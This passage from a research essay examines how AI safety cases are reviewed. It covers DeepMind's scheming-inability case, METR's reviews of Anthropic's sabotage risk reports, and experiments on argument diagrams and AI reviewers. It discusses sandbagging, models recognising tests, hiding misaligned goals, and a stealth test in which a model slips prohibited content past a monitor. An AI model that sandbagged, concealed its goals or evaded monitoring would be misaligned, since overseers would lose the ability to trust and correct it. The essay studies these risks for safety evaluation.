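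Three of the new doubts challenge N directly. A model with stealth but no situational awareness might still cause severe harm if somebody gave it the facts it needed. A model with awareness but little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore recommended arguing that the model lacks both abilities. DeepMind could then replace N with a weaker premise, that a model with neither ability cannot cause severe harm. But T would then need both sets of test results, and would lose its support if either failed.

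### One doubt under both branches

Poor elicitation, sandbagging or evaluation awareness could have made the model look less capable than it was. The reviewers raise this doubt under the stealth tests and again under the situational-awareness tests, where they note that it is the same issue. The list therefore contains 19 distinct doubts, and DeepMind had noted nine of them.

The repetition affects the count of doubts, but it matters more because L1 and L2 both depend on the premise that the tests drew out the model's abilities. If Gemini 2.5 Pro held back during testing, both could fail, and T would lose both routes at once. The argument for model M depends on assumption A in the same way. A single shared node would show this dependence more clearly than two separately numbered doubts, one under each branch.

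DeepMind could try to rule out sandbagging by arguing that a model without situational awareness would not know when to underperform. But its evidence that the model lacks situational awareness comes from tests that sandbagging would invalidate, so the reviewers object that the case assumes what it sets out to show. Even if DeepMind resolved this circularity, the tests could still understate the model's abilities because of ordinary poor elicitation.

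The tests also provided less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated tests would have. In nine of the 11 situational-awareness tasks, the model had to realise that it could finish only by changing a configuration file. Of the other two, one involved repairing a broken tool and the other finding information in logs. A model might fail such tasks because it gives up easily or handles tools badly, even if it understands its situation.

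The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests especially informative. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get prohibited content past a monitoring system. A third test gave some evidence in the opposite direction, since models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

The reviewers weighed the evidence as Assurance 2.0 recommends and judged that the results supported claims about performance on these tests moderately, and claims about abilities in real use only weakly. They reported no numerical scores because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did this work found it a useful discipline but did not find its outputs directly useful.

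### How much credit does the graph deserve?

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues credit their structured method with bringing important concerns to light, but their records make it hard to tell how much the method contributed. The team's pooled notes from the first readings already contained many of the points they later worked out in detail. Everyone could also see at that stage that the safety case was incomplete.

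The team had finished studying CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before those readings, and DeepMind's paper already contained the diagram, so the readings did not test how reviewers work without the method. Members with more experience of AI, model testing and safety engineering also spotted more problems immediately. Training, experience and the pooling of six people's notes could each explain much of the early success.

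When the project ended, the team went back to the first notes and found several significant points that the structured stage had not developed. The case covers whether a model could scheme but not whether it would be inclined to. It treats the ability as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part. A model doesn't need stealth where monitoring doesn't work. The case is also framed as an argument from inability, but it relies on human oversight, which belongs to an argument from control. The reviewers thought they might have developed these points with more time. It may also matter that most of the points concern the approach as a whole, so a reviewer checking one claim at a time has no obvious place to record them.

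No second team spent the same four person-months reviewing the same paper without the structured method. Bloomfield helped create the method, so the team was not a neutral judge of it. The diagram probably helped the reviewers most in finding mismatches, because it gave them a short top claim to compare with the text, and evidence labels to compare with the paper's contents. A careful reader of prose could make the same comparisons, but would first have to work out what to compare.

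### What METR found in prose reports

Anthropic's reports on sabotage, by contrast, are mainly prose. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. They argued against nine ways this could happen and made three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

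In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR put these claims into tables and graded the reasoning and information behind each. The tables had no arrows linking the claims, but METR still traced how doubt about one claim affected another. Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning covered only complex tasks, but the company also used it to argue that the model was unlikely to be concealing a bad motive. That argument assumes such concealment is complex. METR thought the model might conceal a motive by instinct, or might recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing. Either would make the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits for misaligned behaviour, less reliable, and the claim about dangerous goals depended heavily on those results.

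METR found another weak assumption by asking Anthropic about it. METR's checklist of assumptions that the argument probably depended on included several about training pressure on the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down but still have them. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and the report changed as a result. A graph of the published argument could not have revealed the problem, because the relevant facts were in Anthropic's training records.

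METR also recommended that Anthropic specify which evidence, if wrong, would change the conclusion. This is close to asking for the results of a deletion test. The final review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points.

The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, rested on four general claims. One was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) marked only this claim "uncertain". METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic's report contained no thorough analysis of how that affected the model's behaviour. METR then identified three of the eight risk pathways whose assessments relied on the alignment assessment, and marked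 those down too. A dependency graph could have identified those pathways automatically, but only if someone had recorded their links to the alignment assessment.

The review found two more weaknesses through comparison with other documents. Anthropic's judgement that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher rested mainly on a staff survey, in which none of 16 participants thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. METR checked the system card, a document Anthropic publishes with each new model, and found that three of the 16 had at first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, but it did not know enough about the process to judge.

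The other weakness was a missing premise. The Opus 4.6 report lists claims that must hold for its conclusion to apply to later models. METR noticed that the list omits a claim from the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Without that claim, Anthropic had a weaker case that Claude could not sabotage research at another company with poorer safeguards. METR had an earlier list for comparison, which a reviewer of a first safety case would not have.

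METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence was not part of Anthropic's argument.

The METR reviews and the DeepMind review both found unsupported assumptions about how models behave in tests, so reviewers can find this kind of problem with or without a diagram. Comparing the reviews cannot show which format works better, because METR could question Anthropic's staff and see unpublished material, while the other team had little contact with DeepMind. Anthropic could also veto publication of the March review, although METR reports only one small change to avoid revealing confidential details.

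### Later reviews

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report.

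Anthropic's reports have since become more structured. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic divided its misalignment argument into eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", states the premise about completeness that authors often leave out. Even so, Cotra (2026) complained the following month in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify.

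Outside reviewers' access to the evidence has also varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to employees'.

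Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

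## Do people find more errors when an argument's structure is made explicit?

There appears to be no published trial in which reviewers looked for planted flaws in the same safety case presented as a GSN or CAE diagram and as prose, for AI or any other system. Graydon's survey found a similar lack of evidence for the benefits of formal arguments. Supporters of safety-case diagrams often say that diagrams make arguments easier to understand. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) names better comprehension as the key benefit for organisations that adopt GSN. But reviewers also have to notice an argument's errors and omissions.

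Related experiments in education, security and AI measure three different effects. A diagram might help people understand someone else's argument. Practice in drawing diagrams might make people reason better, even when they have no diagram to look at. Or a diagram might help a reviewer notice a premise that the author left out. Evidence for one effect is only weak evidence for the others, since a reader can understand every box in a diagram without noticing that a premise is missing.

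### Understanding an argument

In one test, working professionals did better with a table than with diagrams. In *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017) gave 61 people with an average of about nine years' work experience a security risk assessment for an online bank. Each person saw it as a table, a diagram with icons, or a diagram with text labels instead of icons. They then answered questions such as which weaknesses could lead to an unauthorised transaction through the bank's app.

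| Format | Share of people's answers that were correct | Share of the correct answers that people gave |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 92% | 92% |
| Diagram with text labels | 83% | 77% |
| Diagram with icons | 68% | 62% |

The results leave out five of the 12 questions, because the versions for the diagrams used some of the table's terms by mistake.

Every answer was in the document, so people only had to look things up and follow links. A reviewer does the same when an author has declared an assumption and supported it. The questions didn't cover what would follow if one item were false, which is where a shared node should help most. In a similar comparison, *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models* (Volden-Freberg and Erdogan, 2019) found that people understood graphical and textual notes about risks equally well, but spent 23% less time per task with the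 graphical ones.

An experiment on mathematical proofs had a more encouraging result. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) turned written proofs into interactive pages backed by Lean. A reader can click on a statement to see which earlier steps it relies on, or enter a number that violates an assumption to see which step fails. For example, one theorem states that if a whole number x is greater than 2, then x² − 1 is not prime. This is true because x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1), and both factors are greater than 1 when x is greater than 2. A reader who sets x to 2 can see why the assumption is necessary, because x − 1 is then 1 and x² − 1 is 3, which is prime.

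Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of theorems on interactive pages and another pair as ordinary text with a chatbot to help. They then answered questions from memory, including one about how steps depend on each other and another about whether a premise was necessary. A grader who did not know which version each student had used gave the answers an average of 2.59 out of 3 for the interactive pages and 1.67 for the text and chatbot. But students put shuffled proof steps back in order about equally well, with 93% of pairs in the right order after the interactive pages and 95% after the text.

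Students rated the worked numerical examples as more useful than the links between steps, so the links may explain little of the benefit. Kambhamettu and colleagues also mention an earlier system, e-Proofs, which used videos to link statements to their premises. Students liked it, but it did not measurably improve their understanding. All the proofs in the 2026 experiment were correct and complete, so it tested how well people understand supported assumptions, not whether they can find flaws.

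### Learning to reason by drawing diagrams

The best evidence for argument diagrams comes from teaching. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports on a 12-week seminar at Princeton University in which first-year students turned extracts from philosophy papers into tree diagrams. When an argument needed a claim that its author had not stated, the students added it in a box with a dashed border, which gave them regular practice at supplying missing premises.

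The students took the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, before and after the seminar. On average, the 105 seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, while 56 other first-year students improved by about 0.5. The difference is 0.71 standard deviations, so the average seminar student improved more than roughly three-quarters of the comparison group.

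The university did not assign students to the seminar at random, although many in the comparison group had wanted to take it and could not get a place. The seminar students also spent five and a half hours a week on problem sets and received individual feedback, while the comparison group had no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the diagrams from the effect of the intensive teaching. A seminar that taught the same analysis in prose might have worked just as well.

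The LSAT questions are in prose, so the experiment shows the effect of training students to diagram arguments, not the effect of giving readers a diagram. Some LSAT questions are about unstated assumptions, but the published results are total scores, so they don't show whether students improved on those questions. If the benefit carried over to safety work, it would support training reviewers to diagram arguments, whichever format the developer used for the safety case.

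A 2006 experiment, reported by Lynch, Ashley and colleagues in *Argument diagramming as focusing device*, did assign students at random, and its results were weaker. Law students at the University of Pittsburgh studied transcripts of US Supreme Court hearings, in which a lawyer proposes a rule for deciding the case and the justices test it with hypothetical examples. One lawyer argued that a brief visit to a state should not be enough to give its courts power over the visitor, and a justice brought up someone who receives court papers while flying over the state. Some students diagrammed the rules and examples with a program called LARGO, while others highlighted the text and typed notes.

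Of the 38 students who started, 28 finished. The LARGO group had a higher average score on the final test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among students with low LSAT scores, those who used LARGO did better on some types of question, though not overall. However, dividing 28 students between two tools and three levels of LSAT score leaves only about five in each group. LARGO also gave advice on request, including hints about important passages a student had missed, and these hints could explain the gain.

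A hypothetical example that breaks a lawyer's rule is much like a defeater, or a case that the rule's author overlooked. But the justices had already thought of the examples, so the students had to recognise omissions rather than find them.

### Finding flaws in someone else's argument

In the closest thing to a trial with planted flaws, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates checked ten worked solutions to school arithmetic word problems. Nine of the solutions contained an error, and each student saw all ten in the same format. In the graph format, each quantity was a node linked to the quantities calculated from it.

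| Format | Correctly judged the solution right or wrong | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Readers did significantly better on both measures with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. They judged solutions better with the graph than with the other two interactive formats, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement over plain text may therefore come from features that all three formats shared and plain text lacked, including a summary of the problem and a consistent colour for each quantity.

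The figures for judging solutions right or wrong are also hard to interpret, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. The figures for finding the faulty step are better evidence, because the faulty step is harder to guess. The paper appears to contain at least one copying mistake, since it gives the same overall test statistic for judging solutions, finding the faulty step and time taken.

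One of the nine types of error was a missing step, the nearest equivalent to a missing premise. The format made no significant difference to how often students caught this type of error, or any other single type. But each student saw only one example of each type, and each format had only about 30 students, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

Arithmetic also differs from a safety case because a reader can work out the answer independently. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A student can calculate that the room is 5 feet by 10 feet, or 50 square feet, and notice if a solution never converted inches to feet. A reviewer of model M has no such calculation to show whether the testers drew out all of the model's abilities.

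#### Filling in Toulmin's boxes

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues (2004) used arguments closer to those in a safety case. They recruited 22 employees of a research company, about half with experience in intelligence analysis. Twelve read an article arguing that better health care in the United States could also be cheaper, and ten read one arguing that the Saudi monarchy would not survive the next ten years. The researchers had edited both articles to seem reasonable but leave large gaps, most noticeably by not answering obvious objections.

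Each person rated how sound the argument was, took a short tutorial on Toulmin's model, filled in a template with its six parts, and rated the argument again. The average rating fell by 0.6 points on a five-point scale for the health care article and did not change significantly for the Saudi article. The fall is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction. Nobody reread an article without filling in the template, so rereading alone might have had the same effect. People also didn't have to name a flaw, so a lower rating doesn't show that they had found one.

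In their templates, people listed between 1 and 22 grounds for the Saudi article, although they had all read the same text. Nine of the ten also entered at least one rebuttal, although the article contained none. They may have done so because they noticed the gap, but their diagrams would then hide it from the next reader, whereas an empty rebuttal box would have shown it. The same could happen when someone converts a prose safety case into a graph and, without saying so, adds a premise that its author never stated.

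In a later stage, 20 of the participants rated someone else's completed template and then read the article it was based on. They rated the health care argument 1.2 points less sound as a template than as an article. Weaknesses in the argument may have been easier to see in the template. Cheikes and colleagues think confusion is a more likely explanation, because the people who found the templates hardest to understand tended to mark them down most.

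#### Judging one step at a time

The research organisation Ought tested missing premises more directly in 2020. For each of 49 film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert, an expert read the review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a tree of supporting claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Participants who had not read the review each saw only one step of the tree and estimated how likely its conclusion was. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

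| What the judges saw | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: the claim alone | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| Depth 1: the claim and quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| Depth 2: the claim, supporting claims and quotations | 69% | 91% | 42% |

Accuracy is the share of all claims that the method classified correctly, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that it accepted. The perfect precision at depth 0 means little because the method accepted only two claims. At depth 2, it accepted 10 true claims and 1 false one, but rejected 14 true claims.

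Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results. For each depth, it picked the settings that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. With other settings, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 55%, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The results also do not show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. In one tree, slightly simplified, the argument was:

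- **Claim.** The reviewer is glad that the film's political message reached the world even though China banned the film.
  - The reviewer emphasises what the film says politically about Chinese history.
  - The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
  - The reviewer describes the political controversy over the film.
  - The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

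All four supporting statements could be true and the claim false, because the reviewer might be excited about the film for some other reason. The step also needs the premise that the reviewer was glad to see the political message spread. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked this gap even though they could see the claim and its four premises. The rules allowed the second expert only to quote the review, so the expert could not point out that a premise was missing.

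Ought examined nine false claims that the method accepted under one setting. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. Three of those eight claims may not have been false, and without them, judges missed the absence of key evidence in five of the remaining six. Most of the nine also involved complicated steps, so missing evidence was not the only difficulty.

This casts doubt on the idea that people will notice a missing premise once they see the others together. But nobody judged the same arguments as continuous prose, and prose readers might have done worse. Ought suggested letting the second expert write objections as well as quote, but had not tested this. It would work like adding defeaters to a safety case.

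#### Trusting the layout

A tidy layout may also make a bad argument more convincing. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes a 1989 study by Martin and Harel of trainee primary school teachers. The trainees would accept flawed proofs set out in two columns, with statements in one and reasons in the other, yet reject valid proofs written as paragraphs. A CAE diagram also has a place for the reason behind each step, and a reviewer in a hurry might check only that a reason has been given.

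In another study that Weber describes, 13 mathematics students read a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of them gave a sound mathematical reason. Most of the students did not work out which unstated rule was supposed to connect each line to the earlier ones, the check that would expose a missing warrant. Counting only rejections would have given six successes instead of two.

The nearest evidence on omissions comes from experiments on finding hazards, which Labunets and colleagues summarise. Stålhane and Sindre gave people either written descriptions or diagrams of a system, rather than of an argument about it. The written descriptions were better for finding threats related to the system's functions and its users' behaviour, while the diagrams were better for threats related to its internal workings.

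### The missing trial

Some work on safety-case notation concerns the people who write the cases. The software company BlackBerry QNX refers to some evidence that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because writers set out to find an argument that the system is safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation affects the argument's structure. A trial of reviewers would instead have to give them all the same argument and vary only how it is presented.

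Such a trial could use several short safety cases for invented AI models like M. Each case would have three versions containing the same statements: ordinary prose, an indented list of claims and premises, and a graph. The trial would include the list because a graph might help only by breaking paragraphs into separate claims, with the arrows adding nothing.

The researchers would then plant one flaw in some of the cases by making the same change to all three versions. In M's case, A is the assumption that testers got as much out of M as real users will, and B is the premise that low scores, with M's abilities fully drawn out, rule out noticeable help to novices. The four situations from the first section could become these flaws:

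| Situation | Planted flaw | What the reviewer must point out |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption declared and supported | The records supporting A come from tests of an earlier version of M | The records do not show how thoroughly anyone tested this version |
| Assumption declared without support | The case states A but gives no reason to believe it | Nothing supports A |
| Missing premise | The case leaves out B | M might help novices despite its low scores |
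| Omission | No step considers fraudulent emails | M might help novices write them |

Reviewers would also say whether the top claim would still be supported if A were removed. This tests whether they notice that both branches share an assumption, which is where a graph should most clearly help.

Independent experts would first have to agree that each planted flaw is a flaw, which can be difficult. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, found substantial disagreement among 109 research mathematicians about whether a single argument in undergraduate calculus was valid. Safety arguments are mostly inductive, so experts will probably disagree about them at least as much.

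About half the cases should contain no planted flaw, so that a reviewer who objects to everything gains no advantage. Reviewers should write down what is wrong and why, as the students with the flawed proof did. The graders should not know which format a reviewer saw, so someone would first have to remove remarks such as "the box on the left" from the answers. All reviewers should get the same training and time, with no hints from the software.

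Reviewers differ a great deal, as the two readers in Greenwell and colleagues' study did. Each reviewer should therefore read a different case in each format, in random order, so that researchers can compare the same person's results across formats.

How many reviewers would the trial need? Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of prose readers notice a missing premise and that a graph raises this to 50%. If each person judges one case, the usual approximation for the number of people per format is:

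n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.3 and p₂ is 0.5. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The trial would therefore need 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 people per format. If the graph raised the figure only to 40%, it would need about 350 per format. Fewer people would be needed if each read several cases, but these numbers are still far larger than the groups in most of the experiments above.

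Few people have reviewed AI safety cases, so the reviewers in the trial would probably have to be safety engineers from other industries, who would need some background on AI. AI models would be much easier to recruit as reviewers, but a format that helps them may not help people. The cases would also have to be short, since nobody could repeat a review as long as that of DeepMind's safety case with 90 people per format. A trial with short cases could underestimate the value of graphs, which may help more with long cases, where readers of prose have to remember assumptions from many pages earlier.

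If the indented list worked as well as the graph, developers could number their claims instead of drawing a graph. If the graph helped only with declared assumptions that lack support, a program could list those assumptions with less effort. The results for missing premises and omissions would therefore matter most, because such a program cannot find either.

A fourth group could receive the prose and draw the graph themselves, to test whether the benefit comes from building a graph or reading one. In the MITRE experiment, people took an average of 44 minutes to fill in the template for an article of about 2,000 words and rate it again. The other groups would need the same extra time, because otherwise the fourth group might find more flaws just by spending longer looking.

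## Do explicit premise links help AI reviewers find errors?

Researchers have compared how well AI models find errors in arguments with and without explicit premises. Nearly all the arguments in these experiments were mathematical. The models generally did better when they could see what each step relied on, but the researchers changed other things at the same time. Researchers studying AI reviewers of assurance cases have mostly asked different questions.

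### Checking a step against its premises

A language model usually solves a maths problem in a list of steps, without saying which earlier steps each one uses. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 5 pencils at 2 euros each. A model might reason:

1. The shop starts with 3 × 12 = 38 pencils.
2. It earns 5 × 2 = 10 euros.
3. It has 38 − 5 = 33 pencils left.

Step 3 relies on step 1 but not step 2. Its subtraction is right, but its answer is wrong because step 1 should give 36. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls this an accumulation error, meaning a valid step with a faulty premise.

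They define the premises of a step as a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Let F(s | P) be 1 if a checker can verify step s from the set P, and 0 if not. Then P is a premise set for s if:

F(s | P) = 1, and F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P

The second condition is the deletion test applied to a single step.

The method has three stages. First, a model lists the premises of each step. It then checks each step's calculation in isolation and its logic against only the listed premises. Finally, a program follows the links forward and marks every otherwise correct step that has a faulty premise.

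When asked to list premises, Llama 3.1 70B found 96–98% of them, depending on the set of problems, and GPT-4o found 90–94%. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, found only 60–73%. Missing a premise matters more than adding an unnecessary one, because a checker can't verify a step without all its premises. Asking about each pair of steps separately worked worse, because models then tended to include premises of premises.

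Mukherjee and colleagues report that checking steps against their premises raised accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Some individual results fall outside that range, as these averages show:

| Model | School problems, all earlier steps | School problems, premises only | Competition problems, all earlier steps | Competition problems, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 80% | 67% | 76% |
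| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63% | 81% | 68% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 82% | 70% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 65% | 60% | 55% |

Much of the gain came from accumulation errors, which are steps that go wrong only because they rely on an earlier mistake. In wrong solutions to school problems, GPT-4o's accuracy on these steps rose from 13% to 45%, but its accuracy on steps that contained their own mistake rose only from 48% to 55%. A reviewer mainly needs to find the original mistake, because a program can then trace its effects. The method also caused more false alarms. On correct solutions to competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 78%.

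These early results come from models released in 2024. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference answers for both premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 of its annotations and disagreed with 4 on premises and 5 on errors.

The definition also limits what the method can show about missing premises, because premises can come only from steps already in the solution. If a step needs a statement that is not in the solution, that step has no premise set. The logic check might detect the gap, but Mukherjee and colleagues do not report results for this kind of error separately.

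### Rewriting a whole proof

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on newer models and much harder mathematics. A model rewrites a proof as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and proof written in ordinary mathematical language. One graph records which modules use the conclusions of others. A second records which assumptions a module inherits from the surrounding part of the proof, much as a GSN goal inherits an assumption attached higher up in the argument.

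The rewriting model must not repair the proof, since that would hide the error. Another call compares each module with the original to find claims that have become stronger or weaker and content that has been added or removed. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules that one depends on are correct. In the final stage, calibration, the model decides which objections point to real errors in the original. The checking model does the job of Lean's kernel in a formal proof, but without the kernel's guarantee.

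One example is a faulty solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution first shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly treats this as showing that all the nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. The model found the mistake when the earlier result was written out as a premise next to the lemma's proof.

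Barkallah and colleagues compared the method with simply asking the same model to find errors in the original proof. They used three sets of proofs:

- **Competition problems.** AI models had written 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, and the benchmark labels each step right or wrong. After eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.
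- **Research papers.** The researchers collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later acknowledged. Pseudo-formalization found more of the errors and raised fewer false alarms, but even after eight runs both methods missed roughly 40%.
- **First Proof.** This project tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research, and experts referee the answers. In 16 of these proofs, referees had identified 24 errors. One run of pseudo-formalization found 66% of them, compared with 54% for the ordinary review. About 77% of its objections were correct, compared with 76%.

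The research papers are the most realistic test, but their labels give only the location of each error, so a model could get credit for objecting to the right lemma for the wrong reason. Some apparent false alarms may also be real errors that the authors never announced. First Proof avoids both problems because the referees explained what was wrong, though the difference there is only about three errors out of 24.

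One of the First Proof errors resembles an unsupported assumption in a safety case. The submitted proof explicitly asserted that a relation reverses under a certain operation, and the referees objected that it gave no calculation or argument for this.

### Is it the premises that help?

Pseudo-formalization makes premises explicit, but it also gives the model less to read at once and checks each proof in about ten separate calls. Barkallah and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using the 200 competition solutions:

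| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| One call reviews the original together with the rewritten proof | Better than ordinary review, worse than the full method |
| A separate call checks each original step, with the whole solution in view | Fewer false alarms, but many more missed errors |
| A separate call checks each original step, with only the problem in view | Worse still |
| The full method without the comparison between rewrite and original | Slightly worse than the full method |
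| The full method without a fresh judgement in the last stage | Worse than ordinary review |

Shorter context cannot explain the gain in the first row, because that call's input was longer than an ordinary review's. Repeated checking does not explain the full method's advantage either. The variant in the second row made about as many calls as the full method, but it needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as an ordinary review found in one call. Cutting the context without supplying premises made the results worse, partly because a model that sees only one step cannot detect that an earlier one was wrong.

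The rewrite therefore seems to help by itself, and checking its modules separately adds to the benefit. But besides stating premises, the rewrite gives each variable a single meaning and breaks long passages into smaller claims. No variant kept the original wording and only marked the links. Mukherjee and colleagues did keep the original wording, but they hid the other steps, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of premises from that of shorter context.

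During calibration, the model judges every original step again and can report errors that the module checks missed. When Barkallah and colleagues told the model to accept the module checks' objections as they stood (last row), the results were worse than those of an ordinary review. Some of those objections were artefacts of the rewriting. A tool that split an argument into modules and passed every objection to a human reviewer could therefore waste much of the reviewer's time.

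Wrong links can also cause errors. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that a single wrong link where several chains of reasoning merge can contaminate the final answer. For example, if a model left out the link from the assumption about M's testers to the safeguard branch, M's two branches would look independent.

### AI reviews of GSN arguments

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to review four assurance cases written in GSN, including cases for a pain-relief pump and part of a self-driving system. The models received each case as structured text and reviewed it against four criteria from the GSN standard: whether it conforms to the notation, whether a reader can follow the links from evidence to claims, whether the wording is complete and clear, and whether the premises are convincing enough.

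One of the study's researchers rated all 960 reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, following guidelines agreed with a colleague. The study had no list of known flaws to score the reviews against, so the results reflect that person's opinion of the reviews and don't measure what share of the flaws the models found.

The models did best on notation. On a scale where 1 is totally useful and 5 is not useful, reviews by DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four, averaged 1.9 for notation and about 3 for the other criteria. Even on notation, they made mistakes that a simple program would avoid. All four models missed some duplicate labels and some goals that had no support. In the pump case, two goals had the label G3. The one about giving too much of the drug had no support and the one about giving too little had supporting evidence, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported both as unsupported.

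The models also raised objections about cited documents that they had not been given. A human reviewer with access to the documents would find such objections useless. However, DeepSeek-R1 identified that a design goal and an operation goal in the self-driving case relied on the same test logs, and it output a question about whether the logs covered both. That question is substantive, and the shared evidence in the structure may have prompted it. But Yu and colleagues did not give the models the same cases as ordinary prose, so the study cannot show whether the explicit links helped.

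### Predicting missing links

A program trained on many assurance cases might learn which elements are usually linked. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained graph neural networks to predict these links. The networks combine the text of each element with information about its neighbours. They were tested on 11 cases written by people. Half of the test pairs were linked in the original cases, and half were random pairs with no link.

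The best network had a 0.87 probability of rating a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen non-link, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. Small language models given only the text of the two elements scored between 0.49 and 0.59. Networks trained only on cases written by GPT-4o did much worse on human-written cases than those trained on human-written ones, and the best of them scored 0.67.

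Such a network would be less useful in practice than the score suggests, because real graphs contain far more unlinked pairs than linked ones. The test cases had about 24 elements and 23 links each, so about 529 of the 552 possible directed links were absent. A hypothetical network that accepted 80% of the real links and 20% of the false ones would propose about 18 real links and 106 false ones.

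The scoring also treats the authors' links as complete and correct. If an author forgot a link and the network predicted it, the test would count the prediction as an error. The test therefore measures how closely the network's links match the ones people drew. The network also cannot propose a missing premise, because it only connects elements already in the graph. Ikhwantri and Marijan acknowledge that link prediction may capture structural patterns without ensuring sound logic.

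### Proposing defeaters

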